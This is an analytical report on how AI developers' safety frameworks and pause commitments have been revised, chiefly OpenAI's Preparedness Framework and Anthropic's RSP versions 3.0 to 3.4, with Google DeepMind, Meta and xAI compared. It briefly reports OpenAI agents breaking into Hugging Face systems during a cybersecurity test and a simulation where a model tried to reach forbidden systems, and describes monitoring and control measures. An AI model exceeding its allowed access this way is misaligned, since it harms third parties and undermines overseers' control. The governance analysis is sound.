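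OpenAI's changelog for the 2025 edition has twelve items but omits the removal of the testing requirement. In the closest item, OpenAI says it is providing "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities and will consider a range of techniques. A reader who saw only this item would take the change for a clarification, or even an improvement. OpenAI introduced the list as "key changes", so it did not claim to be complete. But the list included the end of safety drills, so the end of a testing requirement surely belonged on it too.

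According to Goldman and Kahn, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, publicly criticised the company for the omission but welcomed the update to the framework. The blogger thezvi also warned readers, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, not to rely on the appendix as a changelog. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever answered Adler directly. It has not corrected the list in the edition it hosts, which still has the April 2025 date and the same twelve items.

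OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the update as bringing a sharper focus, stronger requirements for minimising risk, and clearer guidance. This is fairly accurate for parts of the new edition, but someone who read only the announcement and the changelog would have had little reason to check whether a test had been dropped.

### What else the changelog left out

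Comparing the two editions turns up other commitments that OpenAI reduced without listing them:

- **Tests during training.** In 2023, OpenAI promised to run its evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. In 2025, it promised tests before deployment, and earlier only if its forecasts and threat models suggested a severe risk during development.
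- **Outside audits.** In 2023, independent third parties were to audit the evaluations and the corresponding safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI promised to work with outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible.
- **Reports to the board.** In 2023, the team running the evaluations was to send a monthly report to the advisory group, the leadership and the board, and the board was to receive appropriate documents without having to ask. In 2025, OpenAI promised a board committee "visibility into processes" and the power to require information.
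- **Reasons for revisions.** In 2023, staff who proposed a change to the framework had to supply the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. In 2025, OpenAI kept the advisory group's review but not this requirement.

The first of these probably matters most for a pause commitment. The hypothetical developer whose model reached a threshold halfway through training knew about it in March only because it was testing during the run. If it had tested only before release, it would have finished the run without having to choose between pausing and editing its rules.

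Some of these changes may have been sensible. A fixed compute trigger is a poor measure of improvements that come from better reasoning methods. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep pace, but it gave this as a general reason for updating the framework and did not tell readers that it had removed the old trigger.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

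In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It did not replace the older framework. According to the new document, the two together describe OpenAI's practices, and they may define catastrophic risk differently.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a different model still in development, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which no OpenAI model had reached before.

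On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was less definite in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it would "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the current text. It gave no date and did not say which clauses would change.

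The same post described measures OpenAI had already taken. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. It already required stronger isolation for software that runs model-written code, and automated monitoring of training and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

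OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release under the existing framework. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with production safeguards off, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

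OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any model reached Critical. That expectation was wrong. OpenAI had also made a firmer commitment to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company slowed down and described the protections it considered necessary against both malicious users and the model itself. It could argue that this amounted to specifying the standard. But the framework contains detailed security controls only for High models, so outsiders had no published Critical standard to check the decision against.

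OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposed that developers write a structured argument about risk before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described its guidelines as early and the full version as an aspiration, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". In early November, OpenAI still used the old terms, rating GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

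OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the fullest account of the new process. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before its release to customers. OpenAI said it now believed that frontier training should be done without live internet access, and that it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet the company's safety standards. These rules go further than the 2025 framework in several respects, especially on the risks of training.

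At the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that the limits would be part of standards shared by all developers, and that each developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before a model passed a set limit. Developers could adjust the limits as confidence in safety methods grew. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits. It suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although its chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories.

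So far, the rewrite announced in August has led to stricter practices but no new text that includes them. OpenAI can still apply these practices, and it says it has accepted delays to do so. But they are set out in a blog post, which has no revision clause. If OpenAI decided to let models use the internet during training again, it would not have to amend the Preparedness Framework, because the ban was never in it.

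### Google DeepMind's softer pause

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without additional safeguards. The company uses early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one of these levels.

In the first edition, Google DeepMind said that if a model triggered the warning before safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. The company had some choice among these steps but much less about the intended result, which was that no model should reach a critical level without appropriate security, or be on sale at that level without appropriate protection against misuse.

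In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its framework to say that its response plan may involve putting deployment or development on hold until adequate safeguards are available, which made a pause one possible response among others. The company also said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. But it made other parts of the framework more specific by recommending a level of security for each threshold and setting out a process for making a safety case before deployment. It also added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's goals.

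The September edition of Google DeepMind's framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI had dropped persuasion, a similar risk, from its own framework five months earlier, on the grounds that it did not fit a framework for severe harm. Google DeepMind also extended its safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its advanced thresholds for AI research. This partly closed a gap, since a model that speeds up AI research can be dangerous before any customer uses it.

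These additions do not reverse the change to the pause rule. A developer with more thresholds must draw up a response plan in more situations, but the plan need not include pausing.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta first identified catastrophic outcomes, then assessed whether a model would contribute to them. It rated a model high risk if the model would significantly help someone bring about such an outcome, and would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. It rated a model critical if the model would uniquely enable the outcome, and would then stop development. Two months later, OpenAI acknowledged Meta's framework as a partial source for its own five criteria.

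Meta's conditions for stopping development are hard to meet. Even if a model makes an attack much easier, Meta need not stop if attackers could have carried out the attack without it. Still, Meta's promise to stop when its conditions are met was plainer than the one Google DeepMind made the same month.

The draft that xAI published in February 2025 applied only to future models not yet in development, so it placed no limits on the models xAI was then selling. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months but missed that deadline. It published the fuller Risk Management Framework in August.

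In the August version, xAI set numerical limits. A model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and should lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Outsiders can check numbers more easily than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize", but numbers are useful only if they are demanding, and a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still meet the honesty limit. Both limits measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on, so neither sets a capability level at which xAI would have to stop training.

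The table covers OpenAI up to the start of December 2026, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI only to September 2025. A version-by-version history of those three developers' later changes is still missing, so their counts are minimums.

| Developer | Editions | Changelog | Largest loosening | Largest tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2, with a rewrite announced in August 2026 | Yes, but incomplete | Self-replication no longer has a level that stops development | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of High cybersecurity models |
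| Google DeepMind | At least 3 | Main changes described in announcements | A hold on development or deployment became optional in February 2025 | Safety-case reviews for some internal deployments |
| Meta | At least 1 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| xAI | At least 2, including the draft | Not established | Not established | A full framework replaced a draft that covered only future models |

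## Deciding how hard the commitment should be to change

A drafter has to decide early how hard it should be for the developer to loosen its promises later. Most of the public argument about this followed version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, which dropped the company's promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Supporters and critics of the change agreed on more than the tone of the debate suggested. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and was among the sharpest critics, thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objected that the company should never have made the promise and should be held accountable for breaking it.

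Taken together, the arguments favour making a few promises that are hard to change and keeping the rest of the plan more flexible. Anthropic and OpenAI have each adopted only part of this design.

### The case for easy revision

Holden Karnofsky led the drafting of version 3.0. He had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. One of his main complaints about the old RSP was its effect on the people who assessed models. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected models at its two highest thresholds to need security against theft by states, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of models reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have that security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years.

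Staff therefore knew that declaring a model over either threshold could badly damage the company, and Karnofsky thought the public would gain little in return. He described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He said he had felt this pressure himself, but he did not think it had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

The mechanism is plausible, since Anthropic's trouble in ruling out its lower research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much room staff had for judgement. But the evidence is mostly the testimony of one insider who was arguing for the change. The pressure also comes from the consequences of a positive finding, so it would arise under any rule that makes those consequences serious. Version 3.0 still has such a rule, under which a model that crosses the threshold for automated R&D may face a delay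 and an outside review. A developer could also reduce the pressure without making the rule easier to change, by letting outsiders make the finding.

Karnofsky also argued that rigid targets can misdirect effort. He counted Anthropic's work against jailbreaks as a partial success for the RSP, because the target was ambitious but achievable. On security, he worried that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems, had drawn attention away from many small fixes that would have made the company safer overall. These are good reasons to choose targets carefully but weaker reasons to make them easy to drop, since the work on jailbreaks succeeded under a rule that Anthropic treated as a condition for launching models.

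Anthropic itself described a collective action problem, in which a company that pauses alone loses its lead to less careful rivals. When it announced version 3.0, it explained why it could not expect others to join a pause. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A company might also be unable to build the safeguards for Anthropic's higher levels alone. As an example, Anthropic quoted RAND's view that level 5, the top of RAND's security scale, is "currently not possible".

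The illustration proves less than it seems to, because the minimum security Anthropic had promised for its next level corresponds roughly to RAND's level 4. Nine months earlier, in version 2.2, Anthropic had called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". The company may have since learned that this was wrong, but it did not explain in the announcement why its estimate had changed.

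In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compared three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise, actually pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use its competitor clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

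That preference depends on how likely a pause seemed. Williams and Freund had already thought one unlikely, so they saw little to lose. Someone who thought Anthropic had a fair chance of keeping its word would see a larger loss. The temptation they describe also remains in version 3.0, under which Anthropic may still rely on that argument if its board and the LTBT approve.

Announcing a change early is also more honest. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to keep the promise, but insisted that the company had still broken it.

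### What a revisable promise is worth

If a company can revise a promise at will, other people learn little from it about what the company will do when keeping it is against the company's interests. Habryka compared the RSP to the privacy policy of a website that promises never to share private messages but keeps the right to change the policy at any time. The policy's current wording gives users little assurance that their messages will stay private.

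In a simple model, the effect of a pause commitment depends on how burdensome it is to revise. Let *D* be the developer's loss from a delay, *S* the value it places on the resulting safety, and *R* the burden of revising the commitment, in effort, reputation or legal risk. Without a commitment, the developer pauses if *D* is less than *S*. With one, it pauses if *D* is less than *S + R*. The commitment therefore changes the decision only when *D* lies between *S* and *S + R*, and has no effect if *R* is zero.

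A higher *R* isn't always better. Let *H* be all the harm that the pause would prevent, including harm to people outside the company. If the developer's losses are the only cost of a pause, the pause is worthwhile whenever *D* is less than *H*. Much of the risk falls on outsiders, so *S* will usually be smaller than *H*, and *R* would ideally equal the difference, *H* − *S*. If *R* is larger, the developer will sometimes pause even though *D* exceeds *H*.

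In these terms, Anthropic's collective-action argument is that *H* is small for a company that pauses alone, because its rivals would build similar systems anyway. But *H* also depends on how others react to the pause. Williams and Freund thought a pause would be a credible sign of danger and might have prompted wider action. Karnofsky expected that, in the politics of early 2026, it would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He thought a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and had written a private document about them, but wasn't confident enough to commit in advance to pausing in any of them. OpenAI's two-week pause of some training in August 2026 is weak evidence either way, since it was short and followed a security incident that was already public.

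Karnofsky also denied that *R* had been zero. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year. That work did make the change harder, but outsiders could not see it and so could not rely on it. Not every change took so much work, either. For version 2.2, Anthropic rewrote only a footnote. A drafter who wants friction should put it in the published procedure and make it apply to footnotes too.

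### Whether Anthropic presented the RSP as unconditional

When accused of breaking a promise, Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always had the right to revise the RSP, and had always said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He is largely right about the text. Even the 2023 version had a revision procedure and an emergency exception, and Williams and Freund trace the broader competitor clause to the second version. Karnofsky also said he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally, as most new kinds of project do.

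Critics replied that readers had reasonably expected smaller changes. One said that adjusting safeguards as the company learned more was different from removing the conditional promise at the centre of the policy. Anthropic's wording encouraged readers to expect smaller changes. As late as May 2025, Anthropic opened its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) by calling it a public commitment, and put the competitor clause in a footnote.

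Some Anthropic employees were more emphatic than the RSP itself. In a 2023 exchange that thezvi reproduces, someone complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Habryka said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound Anthropic. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had only described where the lines were and had not claimed that they would never move. His defence is literally correct, but few readers of the exchange would have guessed that Anthropic might remove the lines altogether.

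Nobody can check Habryka's private conversations, but Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supported his general account. thezvi quotes Thomas as writing that much of the original text, and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024, presented the commitments as far more ironclad than version 3.0 does. Thomas thought this showed poor judgement, including his own. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, though he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

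Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that the company had benefited from the apparent firmness of the RSP, using it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some part in recruitment, but he questioned the claim about regulation because he thought the early commitments were meant to make such rules easier to pass into law.

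Stating a right to revise is only a partial defence. If a company puts the promise on the first page and the exception in a footnote, and its staff repeat only the promise, people will rely on the promise. The drafter can easily remedy this by stating the right to revise, and its limits, directly beside the promise.

### Frameworks as transparency

An intermediate position is that voluntary frameworks give less assurance than people suppose, but are still worth having because they show how a company is thinking about its trade-offs. When Greenblatt objected to the last-minute change in version 2.2, one reply made this argument. Anthropic moved towards this view in version 3.0 with safety goals it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

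Public reporting can influence a company without binding it. Karnofsky said that when staff proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. Williams and Freund also valued the new Risk Reports because they cover models used only inside the company and give the reasons for going ahead.

If the purpose is transparency, however, the document has to describe what the company really intends. Anthropic's record in 2025 was poor by this standard. According to Thomas, staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January of that year, yet in March and May the company published versions 2.1 and 2.2 with the promise to pause still in place. The rewrite was only a proposal at that stage, and the published text may well have been official policy until the board approved the change, which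 thezvi reported it had done only "very recently". Even so, for about a year readers had no way of knowing that the person in charge of improving the policy wanted to remove its central promise. On the transparency view, that is arguably a worse failing than removing the promise.

Outsiders also need time to respond. Greenblatt argued that much of the value of a published policy is that people can criticise it and press for a better one before the company has to apply it, and a last-minute change prevents this. The person defending the transparency view largely agreed and suggested that developers explain in the policy what they think it is for and how they will update it.

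Someone also has to act on what the company discloses. Suppose the invented developer from the first section reports in April that its model has reached the biological threshold, that its security isn't ready, and that training continues. The public would know more than it would after a quiet edit, but training would continue unless staff, customers or a government intervened. Williams and Freund doubted that such a report would cause the same reaction as a pause, and pointed out that Anthropic still judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on reporting, but feared that without fixed tripwires the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

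Wanting to be transparent is a good reason to publish a framework, but not to call its contents commitments. thezvi suggested that Anthropic say it "intends" to do what version 3.0 of its framework sets out. A drafter could use "intend" for everything the company may change freely and "commit" only for promises that are harder to undo.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer relax a promise without rewriting it. The clauses from METR, Anthropic and OpenAI differ in what the developer must announce.

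| Clause | When the developer may use it | What it must announce | What else it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Other developers' scaling poses unacceptable risks, and other remedies, including intensive lobbying, have failed | To employees, the board and state authorities: that it is using the exception, that its scaling is no longer safe, and that AI systems, including its own, pose immediate catastrophic risks | Keep working with governments on limits for every developer |
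| Anthropic, RSP 2.0 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | The overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own | Invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | That it is adjusting its requirements, with information to show that its safeguards are still stronger than the other developer's | Judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm |

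METR asked developers to admit the danger, for which they would then be accountable. OpenAI may use its clause only if it believes the overall risk will hardly rise, which is almost the reverse of what METR asked for. It would have to announce that it had changed its requirements, but a short notice would be enough, and it would not have to describe how dangerous the situation was. Anthropic's clause fell between the two, because the company would have had to acknowledge the danger, presumably in public, although the footnote named no audience.

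OpenAI's clause is stricter in another respect, because it alone requires the developer's safeguards to stay more protective than the other developer's. But this minimum is only as high as the least careful rival's safeguards. If OpenAI blocked 90% of dangerous requests and a competitor blocked 20%, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards considerably and still meet the requirement. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. If several developers had the same clause, each might correctly find that its own change added little risk, even though the changes together added a lot.

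Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it was new. It quoted a summary in which OpenAI mentioned only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The clause in the framework also covers a rival that has developed such a system but not released it, which outsiders would find much harder to check.

OpenAI also tells its internal advisory group to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary deployment. A careless rival could therefore influence the decision without OpenAI invoking the competitor clause or making the announcement it requires. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise it. A drafter can close this gap by requiring the developer to make every argument based on rivals' conduct under the competitor clause.

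Karnofsky, who had worked on METR's proposal, later thought its wording was too strong. The wording relied on tests showing clearly when a model had become dangerous. But Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer in that position can't honestly announce that its scaling is unsafe, so it will be inclined to rewrite the policy and leave the clause unused, as Anthropic did in 2026. A more usable clause would require an announcement the developer can honestly make while the risk is uncertain, such as "we can no longer show that this model is safe, and we are continuing".

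### The options

Under **free revision**, the developer may change anything at any time, as long as it publishes the current text. This suits a document that the company openly calls a plan. In March, the invented developer would raise its threshold and keep training without breaking its word. But other companies and governments would have little reason to rely on the document.

**Revision with a procedure** allows any rule to change but requires fixed steps, such as notice and approval, before a rule is weakened. This raises *R* without requiring the drafter to predict which rules will prove mistaken, so it answers much of Karnofsky's objection to rigid commitments. A determined company can still complete the steps and weaken its commitment, as Anthropic eventually did with version 3.0, and sometimes it should. The procedure gives outsiders time to object and a record to judge.

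With **commitments conditional on rivals from the start**, the developer promises to pause only if certain competitors do the same, or only while it has a clear lead. A company that means this should put it in writing, as Habryka and thezvi both argued. It then has less to retract later, and its competitors have more reason to join. The condition is hard to check because, as Karnofsky pointed out, companies know little about their rivals' safeguards or about models still in training. The drafter must therefore decide what happens when the evidence is missing. Under the conditional promises in Version 3.0, Anthropic may continue in that case. A stricter commitment would require a pause until the company had evidence that a rival was going ahead.

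A **fixed core with a flexible remainder** is probably the best choice for most developers. The core should contain only promises that the company can keep at a known cost, whatever its rivals do and whatever later research shows. Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending or staffing for safety goals, and board approval before the company releases models above a certain capability. The drafter could add a promise to keep existing safeguards, and should certainly include the revision procedure, because a company that can rewrite the procedure can then change everything else.

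Splitting a policy in two protects a pause commitment only if the commitment is in the part that is harder to change. Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the industry, but the same revision procedure covers both, so its own commitments are no harder to change than the rest. Williams and Freund also found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet its commitments. OpenAI has two documents, the Frontier Governance Framework, written for legal compliance, and the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says it will continue to "use and evolve". Its promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, the more flexible of the two.

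An open-ended pause is difficult to put in the core, because nobody can say in advance how much the developer would lose. A short pause is easier. The invented developer could promise to stop training for 30 days whenever a model reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready, and to publish the finding in the first week. In March it would lose a month, which it could plan and budget for. After that it would have to finish the safeguards, stay paused, or propose a weaker rule to people who already knew why it wanted one.

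## Telling a weakening from a clarification

If a procedure makes a commitment harder to weaken than to reword, someone must decide whether each change is a weakening. Anthropic avoids this decision under version 3.4 of its RSP by following the same approval process for every change, whether it corrects a typo or rewrites a threshold. A label such as "minor" therefore affects only how much attention a change gets. If a drafter adds a notice period or an outside vote for weakenings, whether those steps apply depends on the label, so the developer has a reason to call a weakening a clarification.

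### Comparing what the two texts require

To tell a weakening from a clarification, a reader can list the situations in which the old text required a pause and those in which the new text does, then look for any that appear on only one list. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, because replacing "or" with "and" can remove a duty and a page of new text can leave every duty unchanged. Safeguards and reviews need their own lists, since a developer can cut one duty while adding to another. In version 3.0, for example, Anthropic reduced the situations that required a pause and added regular public reports.

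A situation has to be described specifically enough for readers to answer yes or no. For example, the description could be "The model has passed the biological weapons test, and its weights are not yet secure against criminal groups" rather than "The model is dangerous", which is too vague.

If the old and new texts require a pause in the same situations, the change is a clarification. If the new text drops some situations and adds none, the change is a weakening. If it adds some and drops none, the change is a strengthening. If it does both, the change is mixed.

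A small edit to Anthropic's RSP weakened a commitment in some cases and strengthened it in others, but could easily be mistaken for a clarification. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that its Risk Reports would cover an internal model if it might pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) instead compares the internal model with models covered by a prior Risk Report. Suppose the last report covered a powerful internal model, and the company then builds a slightly weaker one that is still riskier than any of its public models. The old text required the next report to cover the new model, but the new text may not. Now suppose the company has released a much stronger public model since the last report and builds an internal model that is equally risky. Only the new text requires the next report to cover that internal model.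 Anthropic's changelog for 3.1 doesn't mention this edit, unless it counts among the "minor edits for style or clarity".

A drafter should treat a mixed change as a weakening until the developer has argued otherwise, because the developer chooses what goes into it. In March, the invented developer could raise its biological threshold, which would let training continue that week, and add a threshold for some capability that no model will have for years. A tally would show one rule loosened and one tightened. Treating a weakening as harmless is also a worse mistake than treating a harmless edit as a weakening. The second delays the developer by a few weeks, but after the first, outsiders may not look closely until the model is finished.

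The presumption could discourage a developer from adding a stricter rule to a package that also loosens another. The developer can avoid this by splitting the package, applying the stricter rule immediately and putting the looser one through the full procedure. To rebut the presumption, the developer should name each situation the revision drops and show that another rule covers it or that it isn't dangerous. Stating that the policy is stronger overall would not be enough.

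When the old text has two reasonable meanings and the developer says it always intended the looser one, the comparison with the new text should use the stricter meaning, unless dated records show that the developer was already applying the looser one. Courts often treat contracts similarly, reading an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. This rule slightly burdens a developer that is honestly fixing a badly worded sentence, but the developer can still make the change if it gives notice and reasons.

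A list of situations cannot be complete, but it should at least include every model the developer is training or using, the next model it plans, and the problem that prompted the edit. An edit that relaxes what the developer must do about a model it already has should go through the full procedure, no matter how much it tightens other requirements.

### The parts that can move

A pause commitment has eight parts that a developer can loosen. Checking each in turn helps to find situations that belong on the lists.

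| Part | How a developer loosens it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Raises the level of capability or risk at which the rule applies | OpenAI, 2025: Critical for AI research went from fully autonomous to superhuman |
| Test | Makes it harder to trip, or accepts weaker evidence of safety | OpenAI, 2025: no more promised tests of fine-tuned versions of closed models |
| Safety margin | Shrinks the gap between the trigger and the danger | RSP 2.0: informal forecasts replaced a sixfold buffer |
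| Safeguard | Accepts weaker protection, or describes it more vaguely | RSP 3.0: security projects replaced a required level of security for automated R&D |
| Scope | Leaves out a kind of model, attacker or use | RSP 2.2: sophisticated insiders |
| Deadline | Moves it later or removes it | RSP 2.0: six months between tests instead of three |
| Consequence | Turns "will" into "may" | Google DeepMind, February 2025: an optional hold |
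| Decision-maker | Gives the decision to someone with more to lose from a delay, or removes a reviewer | RSP 3.1: internal reviewers no longer had to be separate |

Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has promised only to solicit comprehensive internal feedback, which could come from people close to those who wrote the report. This change is easy to miss. The changelog mentions it in general terms, but Anthropic's public log describes two other updates and some smaller edits for style and clarity.

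A weak test can also undermine an unchanged threshold. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* pointed out that the most reassuring answer to the main question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey therefore could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but needed evidence from outside the report to reach that view. It recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%.

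### The automated R&D threshold, from 3.0 to 3.4

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a good case for the comparison, because its two revisions had different effects.

In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The baseline was the rate of progress over a fixed historical period.

In version 3.1, Anthropic replaced this with two routes to the threshold. Under the substitution route, its models would have to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Under the acceleration route, Anthropic would have to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It would also have to be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend "could lead to even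 greater acceleration".

In version 3.4, Anthropic kept the substitution route and made the acceleration route harder to satisfy. Progress must now also be double "the fastest rate of extended progress" the company has observed without significant help from AI, over at least three model generations. Further acceleration must seem likely, whereas before it only had to be possible.

Doubling the rate of progress is hard because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve much less. If it raised the algorithmic gain from threefold to ninefold but left the growth of computing power unchanged, the total gain would be 27-fold, or one and a half normal years of progress.

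### What depends on the threshold

Anthropic's delay commitments and its duty to commission outside reviews both depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning that it crosses this threshold. The review duty covers only Risk Reports with significant redactions, meaning that someone who reads only the public version cannot meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

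The LTBT can require an outside review even if no model has crossed the threshold, but it has no similar power to require a delay. A narrower threshold therefore affects the delay commitments more than the review commitments.

Anthropic's planned protections for automated research also depend on the threshold, but it can complete them early. One has the goal of making Anthropic better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic completed a version of this goal, focused on chemical and biological weapons, on 6 October 2026.

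### Testing the three versions

The table applies each version to seven hypothetical situations. A pace of 1 is the average for 2018 to 2024, so a pace of 2 means two years of average progress in one year. For version 3.0, "AI progress" means progress in capabilities, as Anthropic later said it had intended, and the pace includes everything the company achieves with the model in use. Except where noted, automation is a plausible cause of the extra progress and is likely to speed it up further.

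| Situation | Pace with AI's help | Expected pace without it | Fastest earlier pace without it | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools make up for a shortage of chips | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | No | Yes | No |
| The company hires heavily and buys more chips | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Progress without AI would have slowed from its earlier peak | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
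| Progress has more than doubled, and further acceleration is possible but unlikely | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI could replace all research staff, but a lack of chips limits progress | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The company expects a pace of 3.0 from future models | 1.5 now | 1.0 | 1.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Progress has tripled and is still accelerating | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

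In the chip shortage example, a pace of 1.2 meets the threshold under version 3.1 because it is more than double the 0.5 that Anthropic would expect without AI. It does not meet the threshold under version 3.4, which also requires the pace to reach 2.4, double the earlier record of 1.2.

Version 3.1 is a mixed change from 3.0. It adds three situations that meet the threshold (the chip shortage, the replacement of all research staff, and the doubling expected from future models) but drops the hiring boom. Version 3.4 drops three of the situations that met the 3.1 threshold and adds none. Choosing different numbers would not change that result, because any situation that meets the 3.4 threshold also meets the 3.1 threshold. Version 3.4 is therefore a weakening for this threshold.

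### Was version 3.1 a clarification?

Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications. The statement about voluntary pauses is one, because no earlier version had forbidden them. The reading of "AI progress" as progress in capabilities rather than productivity is another, because that is the more natural meaning of the phrase.

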